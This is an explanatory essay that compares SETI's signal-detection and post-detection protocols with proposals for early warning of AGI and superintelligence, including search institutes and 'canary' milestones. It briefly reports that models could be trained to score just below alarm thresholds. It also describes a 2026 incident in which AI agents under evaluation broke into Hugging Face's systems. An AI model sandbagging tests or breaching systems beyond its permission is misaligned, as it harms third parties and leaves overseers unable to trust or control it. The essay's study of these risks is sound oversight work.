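# Searching for early signs of superintelligence: could a monitoring programme detect advanced AI in time?

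## What an early warning of superintelligence would be, and how SETI looks for a signal

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and at least one company, Safe Superintelligence, exists solely to build one. An early warning would be evidence, available while people could still respond, that a superintelligence is near or already running. Astronomers have worked on a similar problem since 1960. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), they look for something that nobody has observed and whose form nobody knows, so they have had to decide in advance what would count as finding it.

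### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025), a paper on SETI and fast-moving technology, defines AGI as AI that matches human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence as AI that vastly surpasses them. A 2022 survey of AI researchers used a stricter standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet Garrett's definition of AGI years before it met the survey's standard.

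A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. An indicator is something observable whose change people take as evidence that advanced AI is near or present. Test scores are the obvious example, but a developer's electricity use or the share of its programming that AI does could also be indicators.

The lack of an agreed definition makes superintelligence hard to detect in practice, because an alarm needs a threshold. Two observers can read the same test results correctly and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived. A developer can pick whichever definition suits it. Nobody can establish afterwards that an alarm was false, because that requires knowing whether superintelligence had arrived. A system may also surpass the best humans at mathematics long before it surpasses them at running a company, in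 which case no single date marks when it became better at "almost every kind of intellectual work".

SETI faces a version of this difficulty. No instrument can measure intelligence from several light years away, so astronomers look for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology. *The Robots are Coming* (Croft, 2026), a review of methods at Breakthrough Listen, the largest SETI programme to date, explicitly treats technology as a proxy for intelligence. An indicator of advanced AI is also a proxy, and it is useful only to the extent that it is linked to what people care about.

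### Choosing a signal and searching for it

The modern search began when *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (Cocconi and Morrison, 1959) considered how a distant society would signal if it wanted newcomers to find it. Cocconi and Morrison reasoned that it would use radio, which crosses the galaxy and penetrates atmospheres well. A receiver on Earth could hardly scan every frequency for a weak signal, so the sender would choose one that both sides could think of independently. The most common candidate is 1,420 megahertz (MHz), the frequency emitted by neutral hydrogen, which every radio astronomer would know. To prove that the signal was artificial, the sender might transmit pulses counting out small prime numbers.

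Later searches came to rely on narrow bandwidth as a simpler sign that a signal is artificial. Astronomers know of no natural process that would concentrate radio emission into a band a few hertz wide, but transmitters routinely do. The test is appealing because it requires knowledge of natural radio sources, which astronomers have, and almost no knowledge of the aliens.

Frank Drake ran the first search in 1960 at Green Bank, West Virginia. He pointed an 85-foot telescope at two Sun-like stars, listened near the hydrogen frequency and found nothing (Charbonneau 2024, *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*). Breakthrough Listen now does the same work on a much larger scale. Croft describes its standard routine at a single-dish telescope as pointing at a star for five minutes, then at a comparison position for five minutes, and going through the pair three times. A signal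 from the star should appear only when the telescope points at the star, while interference from a mobile phone or a satellite will usually appear at both positions. Software also looks for the slow drift in frequency that the rotation of the Earth and of the transmitter's planet would cause.

Passing these filters proves little, because the largest searches pick up hundreds of millions of interfering signals. Even if only one in a million passed by chance, someone would still have to examine hundreds.

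### A candidate that failed

On 29 April 2019, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded a signal less than 4 Hz wide, near 982 MHz, while observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It lasted about five hours and drifted in frequency, and the software found it only when the telescope was pointed at the star. The signal became known as blc1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1".

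Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, looked for an ordinary explanation for the signal. They confirmed that the equipment had worked and that Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency. The signal's drift in frequency did not match what a car, an aircraft, a satellite or a space probe would produce. The team then repeated the observation with the same telescope, on three days in November 2020 and on five days from 29 April 2021, the second time copying the hours and pointing pattern of the original session. They found nothing near that frequency. This counted against blc1 but was not conclusive, because a transmitter that had been switched off would give the same result.

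A search through the recordings from the original night settled the question. At other frequencies, the team found 36 signals with the same shape as blc1 and 27 more that were its mirror image. All of these also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star, so all were interference. Three of the lookalikes differed from blc1 in frequency by whole multiples of about 2 MHz, the pattern that a clock oscillator in ordinary digital electronics would leave. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that blc1 came from local signals mixing inside some piece of equipment, and that its strength rose and fell in step with the telescope's movements by chance.

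Earlier SETI programmes had relied heavily on looking again at the same target. From this case the team drew up a ten-step checklist that includes searching the archives for similar signals. They also advised observing from two sites at once where practical, because interference from a faulty device near one telescope will not reach another a continent away. The analysis came out more than two years after the signal, but the delay did no harm to astronomy because Proxima Centauri could still be observed.

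### Agreeing beforehand how to announce a discovery

Before finding any signal, SETI researchers also wrote down what a discoverer should do. The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent scientific body, adopted the first such protocol in 1989 and shortened it in 2010. A group that began work in 2022 produced the current version. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited more than 350 people to comment on a late draft, and that 30 filled in the main form.

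The result is the academy's *Declaration of Principles* (2026), whose ratification it announced the same year. Under the declaration, discoverers should first have the evidence examined by several facilities and more than one organisation, using different instruments. They need not disclose these checks while they are under way. Once the investigators agree that the evidence is credible, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and publish the data. Nobody should send a reply until international consultations have taken place.

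The declaration is voluntary, and its drafters chose not to have institutions sign it. Garrett told Space.com, in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that the discoverer will more than likely be someone looking for something else, who may not know that a protocol exists.

### What silence shows

More than sixty years of searching have produced no confirmed signal. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, think it is too early to conclude from this, as many people do, that nobody is out there. They treat the search as a space with eight dimensions, including frequency, direction, distance, signal strength and arrival time, and calculate how much of it the large radio searches have covered. The fraction is roughly the volume of a large hot tub or a small swimming pool compared with that of the Earth's oceans. Other estimates differ by orders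 of magnitude, but all are tiny. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) cites two, of about 10⁻²² and 10⁻¹⁸.

A null result rules out only signals that the search could have detected. According to Wright and colleagues, a Breakthrough Listen survey of 692 stars ruled out continuous narrowband transmitters stronger than about 5 trillion watts near those stars, between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz, at the time of observation. The survey could detect a one-megawatt transmitter only within about 9 light years, and it covered a small patch of sky. Its null result therefore shows only that such beacons, if spread evenly through space, are on average at least about 0.9 light years apart. The survey would probably have missed them even if they were spaced two light years apart throughout the galaxy.

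Suppose someone gives even odds that a thing exists, and runs a search that would find it with probability *c* if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the thing exists falls to 0.5(1 − *c*) / (1 − 0.5*c*). With *c* at 90%, that is about 9%. With *c* at 1%, it is still just under 50%, so the search has provided almost no evidence. The value of *c* depends on where someone searches as well as how much of the space they cover, because some regions are more likely than others to contain the thing. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) raises this objection to volume estimates like Wright's, since much of the space they count may have little or no chance of containing a signal.

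The same reasoning applies to AI. If testers find nothing alarming in a frontier model, how reassuring that is depends on how likely their tests were to reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one.

### What "in time" means

An astronomer who confirms a signal after ten years of checking has still made the discovery. A warning of superintelligence has a deadline. Lead time is the interval between the moment a sign becomes observable and the event it warns of. Response time is how long people need to make use of the sign, and it is a sum:

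response time = measuring + verifying + publishing + deciding + acting

The warning helps only if lead time exceeds response time. Every delay counts, including routine ones. A sign may be observable for months before anyone runs the test that would detect it, and those months count as measurement time. A laboratory may verify a result in a week and then wait for legal review before publishing it.

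The speed of progress affects the two sides of the comparison differently. Garrett has a simple model of this for SETI. He supposes that a civilisation's technology improves exponentially and that astronomers on Earth can detect it only between a lower level, K_min, and an upper one, K_max, beyond which it uses means they do not recognise. The window of detection is then

τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

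where α is the growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Garrett takes the ratio of the two levels to be about a million, which is some twenty doublings. The window therefore lasts about twenty doubling times: 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, around 20 if it doubles every year. The million is a rough guess and steady exponential growth is an assumption (Garrett allows that plateaus would widen the window), but the inverse relation between speed and window follows from the model whatever ratio one picks.

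If an indicator trips a fixed number of doublings before the event, halving the doubling time also halves the lead time. Response time doesn't tend to shrink with it, because committees and legislatures don't meet more often when models improve faster. The same indicator that gave ample notice during slow progress can therefore become useless when progress speeds up.

### Misses and false alarms

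A detector can miss a real event or raise a false alarm when there is no event. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If the alarm is set to sound at fainter signs, it will catch more real events but also raise more false alarms. Requiring stronger signs has the opposite effect.

Better methods can reduce false alarms while missing few additional signals. Croft reports a case in which astronomers used software to group similar-looking interference and discard it. False-positive events fell by 99.3%, while the system recovered only slightly fewer of the artificial signals that the researchers had planted in the data as a test. However, such a test measures misses only for the kinds of signal that researchers think to plant. SETI has few real distant transmitters to practise on, apart from spacecraft such as Voyager, and a programme looking for superintelligence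 would have no known example at all.

The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how much harm each does. Strict verification makes sense in SETI because a false alarm damages the field's credibility, while a star whose signal was missed can usually be observed again. With superintelligence, a false alarm could halt useful work and make people slower to believe the next one, but a miss might be irreparable. Each further round of checking lowers the risk of a false alarm but also delays the response, and a delay past the deadline has the same practical effect as a miss.

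Writers disagree about whether anyone can strike that balance for AI. Some propose a search programme modelled on SETI, with the signals, checks and response agreed in advance. Others expect certain technical milestones to serve as warnings that much larger progress may follow. A more pessimistic group thinks no warning will be recognised in time, however plain the signs look afterwards. A fourth group would watch for AI doing AI research, because an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and years of progress take months or less, would start there.

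## The case for a search programme modelled on SETI

At least three sets of writers have proposed looking for machine intelligence the way astronomers look for extraterrestrials. In 2011 Kevin Kelly and David Eagleman wanted to search the internet for a mind that had arisen there by accident. In 2023 Daniel Castro proposed an institute that would tell the world when somebody had built AGI, and he hoped it would discourage governments from restricting AI before then. In 2025 Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik called for a more rigorous science of AGI than companies or universities were providing.

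### A mind in the internet

Kelly, a writer on technology, published *The Search for Internet Intelligence* (April 2011) on his blog, The Technium, and named the neuroscientist Eagleman as his partner in the project. By Kelly's rough calculation, the links and transistors of the global network were about as complex as the synapses and neurons of one human brain. He thought the network might be only a "mega-toaster", an enormous machine with no surprises in it, and that a mind was unlikely to organise itself out of such a jumble. But he thought the only way to find out was to look, and that a search could succeed by finding much less than a mind, perhaps behaviour at the level of an insect.

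Kelly saw two obstacles. Searchers would have to filter out the huge background of human activity, and they would have to define intelligence well enough to recognise it. He considered the definition much harder and thought the filtering depended on it, because searchers cannot remove human traffic without some idea of what should remain. Astronomers avoid having to define intelligence by looking for anomalies. That works in a lifeless sky, where any lifelike pattern stands out, but such patterns are normal on the internet. Kelly thought it was reasonable to start by looking for anomalies, but that the search should aim for more.

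He also doubted the sign that films had led people to expect, which was a system grabbing resources to keep itself alive. Animals have a drive to survive because they descend from ancestors that fought to survive, but a network has no such ancestors. Even an intelligent one might not care whether it survives.

Kelly closed with a draft manifesto, which admitted that such a mind probably did not exist yet. He also asked sceptics what minimum evidence would convince them. Anyone who answers has to commit to a threshold before seeing the data. Kelly and Eagleman do not seem to have published any results. In a 2014 talk, *Technium Unbound*, Kelly still described a planetary superorganism, and he now counted six billion human minds among its parts. On that account, human activity cannot be filtered out, because it is part of the organism.

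### Castro's SAGI Institute

Castro's proposal began as an argument against taking AI risk seriously. In mid-2023, a group of AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a US technology-policy group, replied in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* (2023) that by the same logic governments should prepare for an alien invasion. Many astronomers think that intelligent aliens may exist, and Stephen Hawking warned that they might come as conquerors, but no country has stopped exploring space for that reason.

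Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, proposed a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, which the centre published on 4 December 2023. He pointed out that people who worried about aliens had set up a research programme, and he wanted the institute to do the same for AI. It would seek agreement on the signs of AGI, tests for it, its levels, and what researchers should do if they found it. Companies and universities could volunteer their results, and whistleblowers could report researchers who were hiding theirs. Two days later, Omaar put the idea to a US Senate forum in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), adding that the institute should settle whom to notify and how.

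Castro argued against two rival models. One was a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published science and reports what experts agree on. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had proposed such a panel for AI that October. Castro replied that research on AGI was much less mature than research on climate, and that a panel of experts who disagreed would give neither clear nor timely advice. Omaar feared that the panel would produce a "brittle consensus" based on limited research, and that its findings would become political.

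The other model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Castro objected that this model treated AI as equivalent to nuclear weapons and would probably bring heavy restrictions. His main complaint about both models was that they would monitor and manage AGI before anyone knew whether it could be built.

He also thought that the United States and China could cooperate on detection even while they competed on everything else, as the Americans and Soviets had on SETI during the Cold War. Charbonneau describes one example of this cooperation, the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, held in the Soviet Union in 1971, where the scientists spent an afternoon discussing whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it.

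Castro treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, and his institute would announce that AGI had arrived, which limits the plan's value as an early warning. If they are the same, the announcement would come with no lead time. If superintelligence comes later, an announcement of AGI could still give warning of it, but how much warning would depend on how quickly superintelligence followed.

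### Definition, measurement and protocol

The AI researchers Begoli and Sadovnik made their case in the last of three essays published together in IEEE Spectrum in April 2025 as *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side*. They complained that companies study the safety and social effects of AGI only as far as their leaders see fit, while universities lack the money for a serious effort. They wanted to copy three parts of SETI: its decision about what to look for, its routine for verifying a candidate signal, and its protocols for what to do after verification.

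Begoli and Sadovnik began with definitions, since people disagree about both "general" and "intelligence". They disagree, for example, about whether a general system must do everything a human can and whether it must be conscious. Begoli and Sadovnik wanted computer scientists to settle such questions together with psychologists, philosophers and specialists in measurement.

They thought the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, was no longer an adequate measure. IQ tests could give a baseline for one dimension of intelligence, and testers would add tasks for creative problem-solving, fast learning, reasoning and the pursuit of goals. But they recognised that these tests were designed for people. A machine may score very high on an IQ test and fail at something much simpler, or it may have abilities that no existing test covers. They therefore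 asked for new evaluations that would detect progress towards AGI as well as its arrival, which makes their proposal more useful as a warning than Castro's.

The essay's proposed protocols would cover how to contain an AGI, whether it is a new form of life and what rights it has. Their principles of validation, openness and international cooperation come from SETI's rules, but the essay doesn't specify who should do what if an AGI is detected.

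### Why search at all

The proposals make a reasonable case. People who think AGI is five years away and people who think it impossible can support the same search without conceding anything to each other. Omaar stressed that the institute would prepare for AGI without assuming that it was imminent, and Castro presented the institute as a compromise for that reason. A search also requires no pause in research, and much of what it produces would be useful even if AGI never came. Kelly expected it to produce better definitions of intelligence and new tools for telecommunications. An agreed test would let outsiders check a company's claims, and a protocol written for AGI would help with smaller surprises.

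Another argument, which none of these papers spells out, concerns timing. People can agree on a threshold more easily before they know whose system will cross it. Once a particular company's system is just below the threshold, the company's investors, rivals and critics all have an interest in where the threshold is set.

The cost of the search is less clear, and none of the proposals contains a budget. Writing definitions and protocols costs little, but testing costs more. Omaar distinguished the SAGI Institute from an "AI Safety Project", proposed by researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere, that would need engineers, access to models and large amounts of computing power. An institute that ran its own tests on frontier models would need much of the same.

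A weak search could also do harm. Castro wanted governments to hold back the strongest measures until the institute reported something, so they would have a reason to wait even if the institute had missed the signs. SETI does not carry this risk, because no policy depends on astronomers finding nothing.

### How far the comparison with SETI holds

AI is made by people, which mostly makes the search easier than SETI. The astronomers who investigated blc1 could not make the signal return, but a developer can run the same model a thousand times, change one thing and run it again. Developers can also stop building AI, whereas nobody can prevent an alien civilisation from existing. But a search for AGI can change the models it examines. Once a test exists, a company can train its models to pass it, or to score just below the level that would bring unwelcome attention. Results also go out of date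 faster than in SETI, because finding no signs of AGI in one model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it a few months later.

Begoli and Sadovnik concede that AGI will probably emerge gradually, so detecting it could take years or even decades, while contact with extraterrestrials could be sudden. Slow emergence gives testers many chances to measure, but it leaves no obvious moment to start a protocol. Unlike the question of where the blc1 signal came from, the question of whether a system that does nine-tenths of what a person can do is "general" may have no right answer.

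Definitions of AGI differ in what they test for as well as in how strict they are. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, cites a 1997 definition based on whether a machine could replace human intelligence in industrial and military operations. Begoli and Sadovnik define AGI as a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A machine might meet either definition first. Castro's levels of AGI would help, since an institute could report each level as systems reached it, though people would then have several thresholds to argue about.

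Narrow bandwidth distinguishes a radio transmitter from a natural source, but no feature distinguishes AI from people as clearly. Developers train language models on human writing, so the models produce similar text. This matters less inside a laboratory than Kelly feared, since everyone there knows which computer is running the model. His filtering problem does apply outside the laboratory, where an AI system acting without permission would leave traces much like those of the people and ordinary software around it.

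The comparison with SETI is weakest on motive. An astronomer who confirms an alien signal has good reason to publish it, and SETI's declaration relies on that. SETI scholars have begun to consider less cooperative outcomes, and *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) is about competition between states and companies after astronomers receive a signal rich in information. With AI, the competition exists from the start. A company may hide a powerful model to keep its lead or avoid regulators, and a company that is raising money may exaggerate what it has. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, observed that large US technology companies were becoming more opaque about their research.

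Castro's channel for whistleblowers, which has no equivalent in SETI, is a sensible answer to concealment, but it works only if an insider knows there is something to report and will risk reporting it. Independent testing is the remedy for exaggeration, as a second observatory is in SETI. Unlike an astronomer observing a star, however, a tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and under Castro's plan developers would take part only if they chose to.

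The same difficulty weakens his hopes for the United States and China. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union could share data on the search for extraterrestrials and reveal little about their own strength, because neither was trying to build what they were searching for. A country that reports an AGI to an international institute shows its rival how far ahead it is. SCSP counted at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI. The two governments could still agree on definitions and tests, which reveal much less than results do.

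### AGI and alien invasion in 2026

Castro called the two dangers very similar because both were hypothetical, unprovable and potentially catastrophic. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, wrongly predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do, and Castro suspected that newer forecasts would also be wrong. Begoli and Sadovnik were more worried, but they noted in 2025 that a large group of scientists thought existing tools would not bring true AGI any closer.

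By late 2026 the comparison has lost most of its force. AGI is still hypothetical in the narrow sense that no agreed test has shown one to exist. But several companies say openly that they intend to build AGI, and their progress can be measured, whereas no one is known to be preparing an invasion of Earth. According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, a United Nations scientific panel found in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can accomplish had been doubling every few months. This trend doesn't prove that AGI will come, but nobody has comparable evidence about aliens. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, told governments to prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

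Castro also wrote that the AI models of 2023 were not the ones that made people fear for humanity's survival. The UN panel has since examined an incident from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long associated with loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said that all three had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But the incident did not require AGI, so an institute that waited for AGI before raising the alarm would not have reported it.

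There is still a case for searching even though Castro's premise is no longer true, and the search matters more if AGI is nearer than he thought. But his argument that it is too early for stronger measures no longer works, because it depended on nobody knowing whether there was anything to manage.

### Who does this work now

Nobody appears to have founded a SAGI Institute. The closest match in name is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the Chinese state helped to set up in 2020. The Beijing institute aims to build AGI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

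Other bodies now do parts of this job. The UK AI Security Institute and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models, including some not yet released, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. This is close to the measurement that Begoli and Sadovnik wanted. But both bodies work for national governments, and they concentrate on particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than on whether a system is generally intelligent.

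Bodies of the type that Castro rejected took on the job of finding consensus. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a month before Castro's article. Bengio, who chairs it, writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired it, and that it brings together experts from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and do not need UN approval for their findings.

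Castro's doubts about such panels have proved partly right. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's other co-chair, told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel warns in its *Preliminary Report* that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, and its next annual report is not due until May 2027. But the panel can move faster when it has to. It released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in within months of the event, on 21 September 2026, by publishing an unedited version.

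Several tasks on Castro's list are still not assigned to anyone. None of the four bodies appears to be responsible for declaring that a system has reached AGI, or to run a channel open to whistleblowers from any country. Individuals keep proposing tests, but nobody has the authority to make one the standard. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, from January 2026, suggests that a judge spend several days training and supervising either a machine or a skilled professional to do remote work. The judge might, for example, teach the subject to run a call-centre desk and then have it take the calls.

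None of them has agreed on what should happen after a detection, either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can inform policy but not prescribe it. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it would have no remit to look for the first AGI if a defence ministry built it.

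## The case that milestones will give notice

Castro's institute would need the authority to announce that AGI had arrived, and nobody has that authority. Some writers think the public could be warned without an announcement, because advanced AI will come only after a series of smaller achievements that anyone can observe. They use the word "canary" for a milestone that people choose in advance because reaching it would show that much larger progress may follow. The name comes from the birds that coal miners took underground because bad air affected birds before people.

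### Etzioni's four canaries

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made this argument in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, which MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. In an interview that October, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, he said he had grown tired of people trading guesses about when superintelligence would come, and wanted observations that could settle the matter. If AI reached the milestones he called canaries, superintelligence was much closer than he thought. If it didn't, superintelligence was still hypothetical and decades or even centuries away.

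Etzioni's first canary was AI that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants to stop depending on her parents for lifts, for example, decides to learn to drive, notices that she parks at the wrong angle, and uses her instructor's advice to correct it. In machine learning, people do nearly all of this. They choose the goal, collect and label the data, and define what counts as an error. The machine then finds the statistical patterns. Etzioni compared calling this "learning" to saying that baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the fish and feed it to them.

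The second canary was the self-driving car. Etzioni wanted driving at a human level, including in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the road, so limited services would not count. The third was an AI doctor. Software could already read some medical images better than people, but a doctor also has to interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues.

The fourth canary was a limited version of the Turing test. Etzioni took his example from Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. He told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. A person knows that "it" means the trophy, and that "it" would mean the bag if the sentence had ended in "too small". Alexa replied that it didn't know. The canary would fall if an assistant could hold a substantive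 conversation on a rich topic.

Etzioni rejected two candidates that were more obvious. The full Turing test would give a warning too late, because a machine that passed it would show that human-level AI had already arrived. Victories at games such as Go were mostly the work of the people who had framed the problem for the machine.

He then promised that if a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design reliable off-switches and to agree on red lines that AI must not cross. Until then, he thought, worrying about superintelligence distracted people from real problems, such as lost jobs and unfair decisions about credit and criminal sentences.

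The article doesn't explain how long "ample" is or how many canaries have to fall. Its wording suggests that one would be enough.

### Choosing canaries from a map

Etzioni picked his canaries by judgement and called the list illustrative. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, proposed a procedure for choosing them. They started from the idea that abilities build on one another, so the ones to watch are those that unlock many others.

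The procedure begins once someone has chosen an event to be warned about, and it has three steps:

1. Ask experts for milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking directly, since no one is an expert on machines that do not exist. It is better to ask machine-learning researchers what their methods cannot do, and psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone, namely overcoming it.
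2. Have the experts draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. They can draw separate maps and merge them, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that progress has to pass through to reach something important. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the procedure with "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. The 2022 survey of AI researchers set a far higher bar for the same term.

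For the first step, Cremer and Whittlestone reused interviews that Cremer had held with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The experts named 34 limitations of AI at the time, from grammar and common sense to conscious perception. The pair connected these limitations with arrows and found three candidate canaries.

One was the ability to represent the world in separate, reusable parts, so that a system can attach a symbol to a thing and move it into a new context (researchers call this variable binding and disentanglement). On the map, this ability supports grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

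Flexible memory, the second candidate, means storing knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve and revise when it learns something new. Five arrows lead from it to abilities that require it: reinterpreting old data, learning from data that keep changing, continuing to learn over time, coping with environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, and drawing analogies with what the system has seen before.

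The third was "positing unobservables", the ability to use ideas not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intention. Cremer and Whittlestone thought it was important for reasoning about causes.

The two of them drew the map without the group of experts that the method calls for, and described it as far from definitive. They acknowledged that adding a few arrows could change which milestones counted as canaries, that a wrong map might direct attention to the wrong research, and that a good one might speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on. They still preferred a rough map to none, and would rather monitor some false canaries than miss a real one.

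Cremer and Whittlestone's most important caveat is that the method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows it, but in some cases this delay might be very short. An arrow shows only the order of two milestones, so even a perfect map would not show how long the delay is. They suggested that later studies add lead times.

The order of the milestones is also less certain than the map suggests. An arrow from A to B means at least that A helps with B. Unless A is strictly necessary, engineers may reach B by another route, without the warning that A was meant to give.

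### The canaries in late 2026

The table below shows roughly where Etzioni's canaries and those of Cremer and Whittlestone stand nearly seven years after Etzioni's article. It separates the Winograd schemas from open conversation because machines mastered them at different times. Several verdicts are matters of judgement, since neither source set a numerical threshold.

| Milestone | State in late 2026 | When | What followed |
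|---|---|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems (Etzioni) | Partly reached: AI agents design and run machine-learning experiments, but people set the overall aims | From about 2024 | More of the routine work of AI research passed to AI |
| Human-level driving (Etzioni) | Partly reached: cars without drivers carry paying passengers, but only in chosen areas | From October 2020 | Slow expansion, city by city |
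| AI doctor (Etzioni) | Partly reached: strong results in simulated consultations, but no system does the whole job | From about 2024 | Use for narrower tasks, mostly under a doctor's supervision |
| Winograd schemas (Etzioni) | Reached | 2019 | Harder versions of the test |
| Substantive conversation (Etzioni) | Reached | 2022–23 | Mass use, heavy investment and a public argument about AI risk |
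| Reusable, separable representations (Cremer and Whittlestone) | Unclear: researchers disagree about what happens inside the models | No date | Grammar and mathematics improved greatly anyway |
| Flexible memory (Cremer and Whittlestone) | Partly reached: models search long documents and keep notes, but learn little after training | Gradually since 2020 | Longer tasks became possible, while continual learning remained unsolved |
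| Positing unobservables (Cremer and Whittlestone) | Largely reached in text, though some researchers doubt that it is real understanding | About 2023 | Better answers about causes and motives |

The clearest collapse of a canary came before Etzioni wrote. In 2019, researchers at his own institute reported a program that scored about 90% on the original Winograd schemas, close to human performance. They suspected that such programs were exploiting quirks in the wording, so they built a larger and harder set. Etzioni could reasonably reply that Alexa still failed, and that a high score is not the same as understanding. But that would make understanding the canary, and the test only a proxy for something nobody can observe directly.

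Conversation supports his case better, because the change was so obvious. In October 2020 he told Stanford HAI that the canaries hadn't yet fallen. He was discussing GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and he took the method's simplicity as a reason not to expect too much. He also said he would start a serious Turing test by giving the machine the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, essays included. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two years later, and in March 2023 it reported that GPT-4, the successor to its earlier models, had scored 1,410 out of 1,600 on the SAT's reading, writing and mathematics sections.

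On a reasonable reading of Etzioni's own standard, one of his "canaries", a milestone that AI had not met in October 2020, had been met by early 2023 at the latest. This is a problem for the other half of his argument, that unmet milestones show human-level AI is decades away, because the milestones unmet in 2020 gave little notice of when even the next one would be met.

### Which milestones came early

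Conversation was last on Etzioni's list but was the first milestone reached. Driving looks easier, since most adults can do it, and companies had been promising driverless cars for years. Only eight months after the article, Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Six years later, such services run in several American and Chinese cities, but no company sells a car that can drive itself wherever a person could.

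Cremer and Whittlestone's experts listed mathematical reasoning as something machine learning lacked, and on the map it depended on a canary, or early-warning milestone, that nobody has seen reached. Yet in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while working with the company's model Claude. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported it.

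Continual learning fits the map better. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) summarised eight interviews with leading figures in AI, held in January 2026, and listed continual learning, long-range planning and robustness among the things that current systems still lacked. On the map, continual learning depends on flexible memory, which is also incomplete, so this gap is to be expected.

AI systems are similarly uneven. Etzioni complained in early 2026 that an agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one, according to GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*. He said that "artificial reliability" was still a way off. This helps to explain why driving and medicine have lagged, since a chatbot can be useful even if it is wrong one time in twenty, but a car that made mistakes that often would kill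 people.

These two canaries also depend on more than AI's ability. An AI doctor needs a regulator's approval and a hospital willing to accept the liability. Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot, interviewed actors playing patients, and in the company's study specialists rated it above primary-care doctors on most measures, but that result didn't put it in charge of a clinic. If law and caution delay such a milestone for a decade after the technology is ready, it will come too late to serve as a warning.

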